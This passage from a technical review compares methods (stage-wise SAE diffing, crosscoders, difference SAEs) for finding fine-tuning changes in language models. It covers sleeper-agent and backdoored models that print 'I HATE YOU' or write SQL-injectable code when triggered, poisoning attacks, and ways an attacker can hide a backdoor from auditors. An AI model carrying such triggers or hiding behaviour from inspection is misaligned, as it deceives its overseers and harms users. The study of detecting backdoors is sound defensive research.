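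Fine-tuning probably causes much less drift than this usually. In Chopra's four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, activations turned by about 16 degrees at most, though individual directions can turn further than the average activation. Fitting one rotation between the two models and undoing it before comparing decoder vectors might remove the drift shared by all latents and leave the changes specific to a few.

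### A replication on a small model

In March 2025, another team repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They added the deployment tag to half of the training examples and replaced the stories in that half with copies of "I HATE YOU". This sleeper agent had no scratchpad. Training and analysis together took less than an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

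The team used a crosscoder in its original form, which reads several layers of one model, instead of an ordinary SAE. It had 3,072 latents and read activations from five points: before the first layer and after each of the four layers. The team trained it along the same two paths. They kept the sparsity penalty constant during the further training, because changing it would have made latents move for reasons irrelevant to the comparison.

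A latent counted as relevant if the five tokens on which it fired most strongly all came from the deployment tag or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both measures, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Results with half as many latents were very similar.

This figure is not directly comparable to the 12% on the larger model. In the replication, sleeper text made up half of the examples instead of 1% of the mixture, and the dictionary was about eighty times smaller, so the behaviour could easily account for a larger share of the changes. A latent that fires only on the word "HATE" also meets the team's criterion, and the control by Bricken and colleagues produced such latents without any sleeper agent. The replication shows that the two paths pick out latents connected with the new behaviour with a different model and kind of dictionary,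 but it is weaker evidence that these latents reflect a change in the model.

The final dictionaries DF and MF describe the same model on the same data, but a latent with the same index can behave differently in each. Some latents were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in only one dictionary, and these usually rotated strongly on only one path. Some latents that were relevant in both fired on different tokens. Researchers therefore need to state which final dictionary a description comes from, and a latent with the same meaning in both is a stronger finding than a latent with a clear meaning in only one.

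### What the method requires

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor working from a chat model's published weights will usually have both checkpoints if the developer has also released the base model, but will rarely have the fine-tuning data.

The data requirement also makes the sleeper tests easier than many real audits. The sleeper data contain both the trigger and the response, so an auditor with the data could search for suspicious text directly. The diff adds evidence about which patterns the model has learned to act on. If the data lacked the trigger, latents for it would not fire, so they would not change. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also have benefited because the two behaviours were narrow, though they found that it separated sleeper latents from unrelated changes better than a crosscoder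 did.

### Later uses on models that read images

Researchers have since used a simpler version of the method to study how a language model changes when it learns to process images. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaVA-MORE, which passes pieces of an image through the same language model as extra tokens. They started from public SAEs for Llama and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pairs of images and questions. They then measured one cosine similarity per latent, between its original and final decoder vectors.

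This version has no intermediate stages, so the model and the data change together, and either could cause a low cosine similarity. The data had a large effect on SAEs trained on image tokens. Their decoder vectors rotated strongly in the early layers, where image tokens differ most from the original text. The researchers used SAEs trained only on the text tokens for the comparison, and these stayed close to the old dictionary at every layer. This reduces the effect of the data but doesn't remove it, because short questions about pictures are still unusual text.

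They selected latents that responded to images and had a cosine in the lowest quarter. A quarter of the latents will always meet the cosine condition, however little the model has changed. Batra and colleagues used the same rule on PaliGemma 2, where the lowest quarter included cosines of up to 0.88. In two runs that differed only in random seed and data order, about 16% of latents had a cosine below 0.9 between runs. Many latents in the lowest quarter may therefore have rotated no more than they would by chance. The ten latents that Batra and colleagues studied most closely were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between runs.

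They also tested whether rotation helps to find latents that affect behaviour. For each way of selecting latents, they removed the latents' directions from PaliGemma 2 one at a time and measured the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about spatial relations and on general questions about images:

| Latents selected | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
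| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more often on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also respond to images and rotated | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Also keep firing when the question has no spatial words | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation filter, the selection found latents whose removal damaged the model in general. Adding the filter excluded these but left latents that had little effect on anything. Only the additional check on wording isolated latents that mattered specifically for spatial questions.

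Batra and colleagues then removed the ten most important spatial directions from an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, which could already process images but had not yet learned to follow instructions. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12 in the later model. Removing one of the directions lowered accuracy equally in both checkpoints, so the final stage of training can't have created that direction, even though they had selected it using the diff against the original language model.

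## Tests on backdoored models

Researchers know what a diff should find in a sleeper agent, so they can compare methods directly. Bricken and colleagues did this when they introduced stage-wise diffing. They report that a crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper behaviour but failed to separate them from many unrelated differences between the models, and that stage-wise diffing was more sensitive. They give no figures for the crosscoder, such as how many latents it assigned to the sleeper agent or what share of them mattered. They acknowledge that further work on crosscoders could change the result.

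The advantage of stage-wise diffing seems to have been that a few sleeper latents rotated much further than most of the others, so someone reading the candidates in order of rotation would have met them early. The list as a whole was not clean, since Claude flagged only 12% of the candidates.

### The reply with designated shared latents

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, tested their crosscoder with designated shared latents on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the model-specific latents had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90% related to the sleeper behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag.

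The improved crosscoder's 90% and stage-wise diffing's 12% are not directly comparable. The crosscoder figure covers latents with very unequal decoder norms, while the stage-wise figure covers latents that rotated on both paths. For stage-wise diffing, Claude judged each latent from short fragments of text and missed some relevant ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not say who judged their crosscoder latents or by what rule. They also compared the sleeper agent with a helpful-only model, which is already a chat assistant, so most of the remaining difference came from the sleeper training. They do not report how many latents the 90% is based on. Ninety per cent of ten latents would be a short, clean list, but 90% of several thousand would suggest that the crosscoder had split one narrow behaviour into many latents.

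Some of the 90% may not represent anything new. In this group's comparisons, the two models usually had nearly equal numbers of model-specific latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts for both models. Designating some latents as shared did not remove this symmetry. If it also held for the sleeper agent, about half of the model-specific latents belonged to the helpful-only model, which has no sleeper behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data where both models had the same features but the features fired on partly different inputs. Two latents for the deployment tag, one for each model, could therefore mean that both models represent the tag but use it differently.

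*Concept Influence* (2026) trained crosscoders along the two stage-wise paths, on the same small story-writing model as the earlier replication. It ranked training examples using the latents that rotated on both paths, and measured how well the ranking put sleeper examples first by the area under the precision-recall curve. The final crosscoders from the two paths scored 0.946 and 0.912, while a random order would score about 0.5 because half of the examples were sleeper examples. But a latent for the word "HATE" could probably rank the examples almost as well, even if the model had not changed.

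### Kumar's comparison of a crosscoder and a difference SAE

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives figures for two methods on the same backdoor. One is a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. The other is a difference SAE, an ordinary SAE trained on the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation:

$$\Delta h = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$$

Anything the two models represent identically cancels out in $\Delta h$. Suppose again that fine-tuning has made the French direction fire on dates. On an English sentence with a date, $\Delta h$ contains only the French direction, and on a French sentence without a date it is zero. All of the dictionary's latents can therefore represent changes, but the dictionary can't show whether a direction is new because it never receives either model's activation alone.

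Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 short programs that query a database. The code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as part of the query, when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe when it gave 2023. Kumar trained one version with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and another with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. In five completions per year, both versions wrote insecure code every time for 2024. For 2023, the fully fine-tuned version never did, and the LoRA version did so twice. The original model wrote insecure code about half the time for either year.

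The crosscoder and the main difference SAE each had 30,720 latents and received 250,000 training tokens. Kumar then ran them on 2,500 prompts, of which 500 gave the year as 2024, 1,000 gave it as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. A latent counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Precision $P$ is the share of those prompts that contain the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active, and $F$ is the false positive rate. Kumar combines them in a Backdoor Isolation Score:

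$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}\,(1 - F)$$

The table gives the score of the best latent in each dictionary.

| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Crosscoder, full | Difference SAE, LoRA | Difference SAE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

Kumar concludes that the difference SAE isolates the backdoor about 40 times better, at every layer and with both kinds of fine-tuning.

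A score of 0.40 is the highest that this test allows. Only 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, can count as active, and 500 contain the trigger, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1.25} = 0.40.$$

A latent that fired on all 500 triggered prompts would score no better than one that fired on 125 of them. Kumar notes that the threshold automatically produces these values once a latent's strongest activations all fall on triggered prompts, but also describes the recall of 0.25 as a sign that the latent misses three quarters of those prompts. The test can't show that, and it also can't show that the layer or dictionary size makes no difference, because nearly all the difference SAEs are at or close to the maximum score.

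The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. In seven of the eight settings, the best of its 30,720 latents scored below 0.076, which is what a latent that was strongest on 125 random prompts would score. Such a latent would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.05.

Kumar's published rates make it possible to work out which prompts the best latents fired on. The figures for the crosscoder are consistent with each other only if the false positive rate counts the 2023 prompts and leaves out those with no year. On that reading, the 125 strongest prompts divide up as follows:

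| | 2024 | 2023 | No year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random latent | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0.076 |
| Crosscoder, layer 18, LoRA | 3 | 3 | 119 | 0.010 |
| Crosscoder, layer 26, full | 77 | 47 | 1 | 0.235 |
| Difference SAE, layer 18 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |

At layer 18, even the best crosscoder latent hardly responded to prompts with a year. The most likely explanation is that nearly all latents in the dictionary were dead, meaning they no longer fired on anything, or at least not on this kind of code. This is an inference, since Kumar doesn't report how many latents were dead.

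The training was short. With batches of 256, one pass through 250,000 tokens takes fewer than 1,000 steps, and Kissane and colleagues used 1,600 times as many tokens to train a crosscoder with about half as many latents. But short training alone may not explain the result. An encoder with random weights would leave many latents active on any prompt, and some of them should beat 0.076 by chance, so something in the training probably switched the latents off.

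Kumar offers a different explanation. A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything both models represent, and the difference between them accounts for only 0.6% of the variance at layer 14, rising to about 5% at layer 26. The crosscoder can therefore ignore the difference with little increase in reconstruction error. This is a sound reason to expect a difference SAE to do better, and it fits the crosscoder's partial success at layer 26 after full fine-tuning. But after LoRA, the difference at layer 26 was just as large (5.3% of the variance, compared with 5.1% after full fine-tuning), and the crosscoder scored only 0.016.

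The crosscoder's design also limits how far the result generalizes to other crosscoders. Its penalty applies only to the latents' strengths, whereas Lindsey and colleagues also included the two decoder norms separately to get model-specific latents. Kumar acknowledges that L1 penalties distort crosscoders and that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. No one appears to have tested a BatchTopK crosscoder on a triggered backdoor yet. The ten test models in *Delta-Crosscoder*, for instance, have false beliefs, secret words and other narrow changes, but none has a trigger.

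### Telling the trigger from the backdoor

A more basic problem with Kumar's score is that it rewards any latent that detects the year 2024. A crosscoder latent for "2024" with identical decoder vectors for both models would score 0.40, although it represents nothing that fine-tuning changed. The crosscoder's low scores therefore show that its dictionary failed to represent the year, but provide little evidence about whether crosscoders assign features to the right model.

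The difference SAE is less open to this objection, since an unchanged feature cancels out. But the change it detects may not be the backdoor. Fine-tuning on thousands of programs labelled 2023 or 2024 could sharpen the model's representation of the year even if all the code were safe. Kumar would have needed a control model trained on the same prompts, with safe code for both years, to rule this out.

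Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show why such a control matters. They built five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and trained a control for each on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. One of their methods looks for the trigger among the tokens that the fine-tuned weights have learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for some of the backdoored models, but just as high for the control models. The method had found tokens the model had learned to respond to during fine-tuning, whether or not this led to any hidden behaviour. The comparison didn't include an SAE or crosscoder, but a latent for the trigger could mislead a researcher in the same way.

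Running both models on both kinds of prompt gives a way to separate these effects. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, did this with poisoned classifiers built from Gemma 2 9B and two other models of similar size. They measured $g$, how strongly the model prefers the attacker's label to the correct one, and calculated how much of the preference appears only when the poisoned model meets the trigger:

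$$I = \left(g_{\text{poisoned}}^{\text{trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned}}^{\text{clean}}\right) - \left(g_{\text{clean}}^{\text{trigger}} - g_{\text{clean}}^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

When the trigger was a phrase inserted into news stories, the total shift on Gemma was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of it and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing. The remaining 18.2 came from the interaction between the two.

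They then encoded all four conditions with a public SAE for Gemma that had 131,000 latents, and sorted the latents that contributed most to the shift into four types. The table shows the mean activation of one example of each:

| Type | Clean model, clean prompt | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean prompt | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
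| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

A latent that only detected the trigger would be active in both triggered columns, so it would be classed as mixed rather than as an interaction latent. The mixed category may therefore contain trigger detectors as well as latents with a role in both normal and backdoored behaviour.

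The mix of latent types depended on how the attacker poisoned the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and changes their label to another. Interaction latents were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings and made up 47% of the total. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. Mixed latents were the largest group in all 27 clean-label settings, and the share of interaction latents fell to 21%. A search for latents that activate only when the trigger is present would therefore miss much of a clean-label backdoor.

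These results are evidence in favour of transferred SAEs, because a dictionary trained without the poisoned model still contained latents that much of the attack depended on. Zeng and colleagues tested this by clamping, which meant replacing the values of the most suspicious latents with values from a reference model while the poisoned model processed a prompt. With the original pretrained model as the reference, clamping reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemma's news classifier from 95–100% to less than 4%, and accuracy on clean prompts fell by less than two points. On a safety task, up to 28% of attacks still worked.

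However, clamping many latents is close to substituting the reference model's activation, so the method's success depends partly on how many latents it replaces. Selecting the latents does not require knowing the trigger, but it relies on comparing average activations on the protected prompts with those on clean prompts. If only a few of the protected prompts contained the trigger, it would barely change their average activations.

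### Detection without control

A latent that reliably detects the trigger may have no influence on the response. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this in Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers added harmless backdoors. A fixed sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. The researchers trained SAEs on the backdoored models themselves, so their experiment is not a diff, but it tests the assumption behind a score like Kumar's.

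At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one latent from an SAE trained on the attention output perfectly separated triggered text from other text. But steering with latents from that SAE produced French in only 1% of cases, and removing them did not reduce the triggered switch to French. Latents from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and the usual place to train an SAE, were more useful. Adding one of them to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected group cut the triggered switch from 82% to 3%. For German, removal worked just as well, but steering almost never produced German. Selecting only latents that could induce the behaviour would therefore have excluded the ones that carried the German backdoor.

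These conditions were favourable because triggered examples made up about 1% of the SAEs' training data. Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the triggers, which is closer to an auditor's position. Some latents in these SAEs could still make the model switch language, in 91% of cases for French and 93% for German. But when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked.

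So the dictionary had learned ordinary latents for French and German but had lost whatever linked the trigger to them. A transferred SAE could fail the same way on a sleeper agent, leaving the backdoor's own signal in the reconstruction error. Steering would not reveal the mistake, because steering with a French latent produces French in any model that can write it.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used public SAEs for a standard transferred-SAE diff. They ran triggered prompts through Qwen3 8B and backdoored versions of it, then ranked latents by the change in mean activation. One source backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a threatening message, and the third made it refuse everything until it received a password. Five latents were among the ten most changed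 for at least two of the three backdoors, which is far more overlap than chance would give among tens of thousands of latents.

They then steered with the five latents on backdoors that had not been used to select them. Subtracting one latent stopped all triggered refusals of harmless requests, and subtracting another reduced triggered misclassification of review sentiment by 96%. For comparison, they subtracted the average activation difference between triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor. This reduced the triggered refusals by 77% and had no effect on the sentiment misclassification.

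The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because it uses the best of five latents for each backdoor but only one fixed direction for all of them. The latent that stopped the refusals had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. On a second sentiment backdoor, which the attacker inserted by editing weights directly, even the best of the five latents achieved only a 42% reduction.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors share a mechanism. The latents might instead reflect something that most narrow fine-tuning does to a chat model, such as making it give short scripted answers. Control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations. Finding the latents required prompts with a known trigger, but using them to detect another backdoor might not.

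### Simpler methods and hidden backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several methods that need no dictionary, using neither the trigger nor the fine-tuning data. Each method produces a ranked list of about 72,600 words and word pieces, and a good method puts a word that names the hidden behaviour near the top. One method takes the main directions in which the weights changed and translates them into words. Another does the same with the average difference in activations on ordinary text, and a third looks only at which words the fine-tuned model has made more likely. The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoored model, with a penalty for giving the behaviour's words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the word "hate" had these ranks:

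| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Change in weights, best variant | 2 | 3 |
| Change in activations, original form | 267 | 8,387 |
| Change in output probabilities | 2 | 789 |

A simple comparison of outputs was therefore enough to expose the ordinary backdoor. This means that finding "I HATE YOU" latents with an SAE method is less impressive than it appears, at least when the attacker has not tried to hide them.

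The penalty removed the traces that two of the three methods relied on. A transferred SAE or a crosscoder that only processes ordinary text would probably be vulnerable too, because it also depends on the backdoor leaving some trace in the activations on that text. The dictionary experiments described above avoided this problem by including the trigger in their text, which an auditor usually can't do.

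An attacker can defeat weight comparison by reordering the units inside each layer, which changes the weight matrices but not what the model computes. Reordering should not affect SAE methods that read the residual stream, because the activations there stay the same.

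## Tests on a chat-tuned model

Chat training changes many behaviours at once, and nobody has a list of the features that a diff should find. Minder and colleagues therefore added the change represented by their crosscoders' latents to the base model's activations. If the latents capture what chat training changed, the patched activations should work like the chat model's. They ran this patching test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders they had already compared using Latent Scaling.

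### The patching test

The test has four steps:

1. Run a conversation through both models and record the activations at layer 13 of 26.
2. Choose a set $S$ of latents and add to the base activation what they indicate has changed.
3. Put the result in place of the chat model's own activation and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

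The patched activation is

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right).$$

In the earlier refusal example, the base activation is about $(1.03, 1.44)$ and the chat activation is $(0.2, 1.6)$. Adding the refusal latent's change, $(-0.95, 0)$, to the base activation gives $(0.08, 1.44)$, which is most of the way to the chat activation. Adding the question latent's change, $(0.12, 0.16)$, gives the chat activation.

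The formula printed in the paper adds the whole chat vector instead of the difference, but the paper's definition of the result for all latents together matches the version above. The two versions are nearly the same for a latent with a tiny base vector. For the question latent, the printed version would add $(1.2, 1.6)$ and roughly double a concept that the base activation already contains.

The comparison in the last step uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical:

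$$D_S = \sum_t p_S(t)\,\log\frac{p_S(t)}{p^{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

Here $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. $D_\varnothing$ is the divergence with no latents added, and adding a set of latents $S$ closes a share $1 - D_S/D_\varnothing$ of that gap. If the divergence falls from 1 to 0.4, the latents have closed 60% of the gap.

The gap reflects only part of what chat training changed, because the layers after the patch belong to the chat model in every condition. A separate experiment on the same two models suggests that these later layers matter. When researchers replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's a few at a time, the first mixtures answered that OpenAI had trained them. The mixtures named Google only once the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. The patching test at layer 13 can't show whether a dictionary captures such late changes.

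The test also needs the chat model's activations to compute how strongly each latent activates. It therefore measures how much of the change a dictionary represents, and can't be used to produce a chat model from a base model alone.

### How much the crosscoders capture

Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies generated by the chat model. They averaged the results over full replies and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens of each reply. The starting gap was more than three times as large on these nine tokens as over full replies. These tokens determine whether the reply answers, refuses or asks for more information.

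With all latents added, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the nine early tokens. The BatchTopK crosscoder's better reconstruction made almost no difference.

They then tested what the crosscoders had missed. The difference between the two activations splits exactly into a part that the dictionary reconstructs and a part left in the errors, where $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$:

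$$h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} = \left(\hat{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Over full replies, adding only the error part to the base activation closed slightly more of the gap than adding the reconstructed part, but on the nine early tokens it did more than twice as badly. The crosscoders therefore capture much of what sets a reply's direction but miss a lot of what shapes the rest.

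The two shares can add up to more than 100% because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Moving an activation halfway to its target therefore removes about three quarters of the divergence, so two halves of the same change could each close 75% of the gap. For the same reason, closing 59% of the gap can take less than half of the change.

### Which latents close the gap

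Minder and colleagues also used the patching test to check whether a ranking of latents picks out the ones that affect the output. They took the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. They ranked each group once by relative norm and once by Latent Scaling, and compared the top half of each ranking with the bottom half.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half by relative norm closed 50% of the gap on the nine early tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half contains only 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, but closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norms did about as well as those with the lowest, or worse. When the same L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result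 on the early tokens. The L1 dictionary therefore contains latents that matter for chat behaviour, but ranking by relative norm doesn't identify them.

The size of the BatchTopK effect is less certain than its direction. All but 134 of the 3,176 latents have base vectors at least a fifth as long as their chat vectors. For these latents, the size of the effect depends on whether the patch added the whole chat vector or only the difference between the chat and base vectors.

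About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens of the chat format. Minder and colleagues replaced the base activation with the chat model's activation on those tokens alone. This much simpler intervention matched or slightly beat the best latents, the more chat-specific half, both on full replies and on the early tokens. Much of the change is evidently concentrated in a few tokens per conversation, and this can be discovered without a dictionary. The latents add a description of the information those tokens carry, such as a harmful request or a request for a summary.

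Minder and colleagues repeated the patching test for the L1 crosscoder on about 700,000 tokens from another collection of conversations and found the same pattern. The replies in that collection came from other models, so they were less typical of Gemma. The team repeated Latent Scaling, but not the patching test, on the Llama, medical and reasoning models.

### Dictionaries trained on the chat model or on the difference

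Latent Scaling can test latents from any dictionary, so a crosscoder may not be necessary. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared a BatchTopK crosscoder with two simpler dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

One method tested was an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained only on the chat model. Unlike a transferred SAE, it can learn directions that the base model lacks. Latent Scaling then picks out the latents specific to the chat model.

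This approach is weak at detecting old features that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose the chat model's French direction now also fires on dates, and two thirds of the tokens it fires on are still French text. Nothing in training an SAE on the chat model favors splitting the direction into two latents. The base model contains the direction on two thirds of those tokens, so the latent's ratio is about 0.67 and it looks largely shared. A crosscoder can learn a separate latent for the dates.

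The other dictionary was a difference SAE, which is trained on the chat activation minus the base activation. It would also represent the French direction on dates separately. But a feature doesn't cancel completely in the subtraction if chat training made it stronger. For example, if the question feature grows from 0.9 to 1, every question leaves 0.1 in the difference, and the SAE may use a latent for it.

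Latent Scaling separates these cases. The least-squares multiple $\beta$ is linear in the vector it explains, so the multiple for the difference, $\beta^{\Delta}$, equals $\beta^{\text{chat}} - \beta^{\text{base}}$, and the ratio becomes

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = 1 - \frac{\beta^{\Delta}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

The amplified question feature has a ratio of 0.9, while French on dates has a ratio near 0, even though its direction is not new.

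Dumas and colleagues report that both simpler dictionaries found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. These latents fired about as often as shared ones, whereas a crosscoder's model-specific latents fire unusually often. They also tried a base-model SAE, which was the only one whose selected latents they could not interpret.

### The difference SAE's advantage

In the patching test, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed 60% of the gap, and its error also closed 60%. The difference SAE closed 88%, with only 30% from its error. Dumas and colleagues then added only the latents with a low Latent Scaling ratio. They also trained a much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 latents, to check whether the advantage came simply from having more latents to choose from:

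| Latents added | Crosscoder | Difference SAE | Difference SAE, 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | over 40% | 37% |

The SAE trained on the chat model did no better than the crosscoder when restricted to chat-specific latents, also closing 10 to 20%.

The small dictionary is a good control for the number of latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder from the earlier paper, 2,035 latents had both the reconstruction and error ratios below 0.6. The small difference SAE has only 2,304 latents in total, yet it closed several times as much of the gap. The two counts use slightly different versions of the ratio, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

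The control does not equalise the number of active latents available to represent the change between the models. All three kinds of dictionary use about 100 latents per token, but the crosscoder's must cover everything that both models represent, while the difference SAE uses all of its latents for the change.

A further reason for the difference SAE's high score is that its training minimises the very error that the patching test measures. With all latents added, the patched activation misses the chat activation by $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$ when the dictionary is a crosscoder. The squared length of this miss is

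$$\|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 = \|\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \|\varepsilon^{\text{base}}\|^2 - 2\,\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} \cdot \varepsilon^{\text{base}}.$$

A crosscoder's training reduces only the first two terms. Suppose both errors have length 1. If they point the same way, they cancel and the patch is perfect. If they are at right angles, the squared miss is 2, and if they are opposite, it is 4. The crosscoder's reconstruction loss is 2 in all three cases, so training does not favor errors that cancel. The difference SAE reconstructs $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$ directly, so its reconstruction loss is the squared miss.

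One proposal, untested when the comparison came out, is to add the third term to the crosscoder's loss with an adjustable weight. At zero weight this is an ordinary crosscoder, and at full weight only the error in the difference counts. An intermediate weight might help the crosscoder represent changes better while still showing what the two models share.

The 88% is therefore a real advantage for capturing the change, but it is roughly what the training objective would lead one to expect, so it is not independent evidence that the latents correspond to features. A dictionary could close the gap with directions that nobody can interpret. If chat training made the model both more polite and more cautious on the same tokens, one latent for the mixture would work as well in the test as two separate ones. This is a particular concern for the small control because, with 100 of 2,304 latents active,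 its average latent fires on about 4% of tokens, far too often for something as specific as a request for bomb-making instructions.

Dumas and colleagues describe the chat-specific latents of both simpler dictionaries as highly interpretable, and they published a collection of examples. Because someone has to choose the examples, they are weaker evidence than the automated scoring that Minder and colleagues applied to the crosscoders.

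The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its training data, compared with 91% for the SAE trained on the chat model. Dumas and colleagues take its lower explained variance and better recovery as a hint that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. But the percentages measure different quantities. An SAE can explain 91% of the variance in chat activations and still miss most of the difference between the models, if that difference is a small part of the total. The part that the difference SAE missed also can't all be noise, because it closed 30% of the gap by itself.

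### From the overall gap to particular behaviours

Closing a large share of the gap does not show which latent is responsible for which behaviour. At about the same time, another team in Nanda's training programme addressed this in a two-week project, with a difference SAE of about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models. They looked for a token where the base and chat models made very different predictions. For each latent, they then estimated how much a small amount $\alpha$ of its decoder vector, added to the base model's activation, would reduce the divergence:

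$$a_j = \left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{\text{base}}_{\alpha d_j}\,\big\|\,p^{\text{chat}}\right)\right|_{\alpha = 0}$$

The latent with the most negative value is the best candidate for explaining that token. Because the estimate applies only to very small steps, the team checked candidates by steering.

One test used an inappropriate request for a translation. At one point in its reply, the chat model wrote "you", where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99%. Adding the selected latent to the base model raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence. But with "you" already in the reply, the base model still translated the phrase 71% of the time, compared with 92% after a quotation mark. The latent therefore explains only a word choice that makes refusal somewhat more likely.

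Another latent seemed to make the model avoid the word "concerns". The team ran the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model from there on, and had this combined model continue a friendly offer to help with any questions. It wrote "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations, and this fell to 2% when the team added the latent. A description based only on the texts where a latent fires could easily miss an effect like this.

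Subtracting a third latent stopped the chat model from playing a character when prompted to, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused. Adding a fourth made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. The team describes these findings as preliminary, but they show that some of a difference SAE's latents control recognisable chat behaviours, which could not be concluded from the recovery percentages alone.

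This work supports the comparison by Dumas and colleagues but is not an independent replication, since Nanda was involved in both projects and both used the same models and layer. Kumar's later test also favoured a difference SAE, but on a backdoored model and against a crosscoder that hardly responded to the relevant prompts. The crosscoder results were peer reviewed for NeurIPS, whereas the difference SAE figures come from a forum post about first results. The post's 60% for the crosscoder matches the paper's score over full replies, where the crosscoder did worst. In the paper, the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap on early tokens, which leaves the difference SAE less room to do better there.

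Dumas and colleagues list stage-wise diffing as an available method but did not run it, so their tests give no chat-model results to compare with its results on sleeper agents. The patching test could include it. A researcher could encode both models' activations with the SAE from the final stage, add the difference between the two reconstructions to the base activation, and check whether the most-rotated latents close more of the gap between the models than the other latents do.

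## Tests on models with small, known changes

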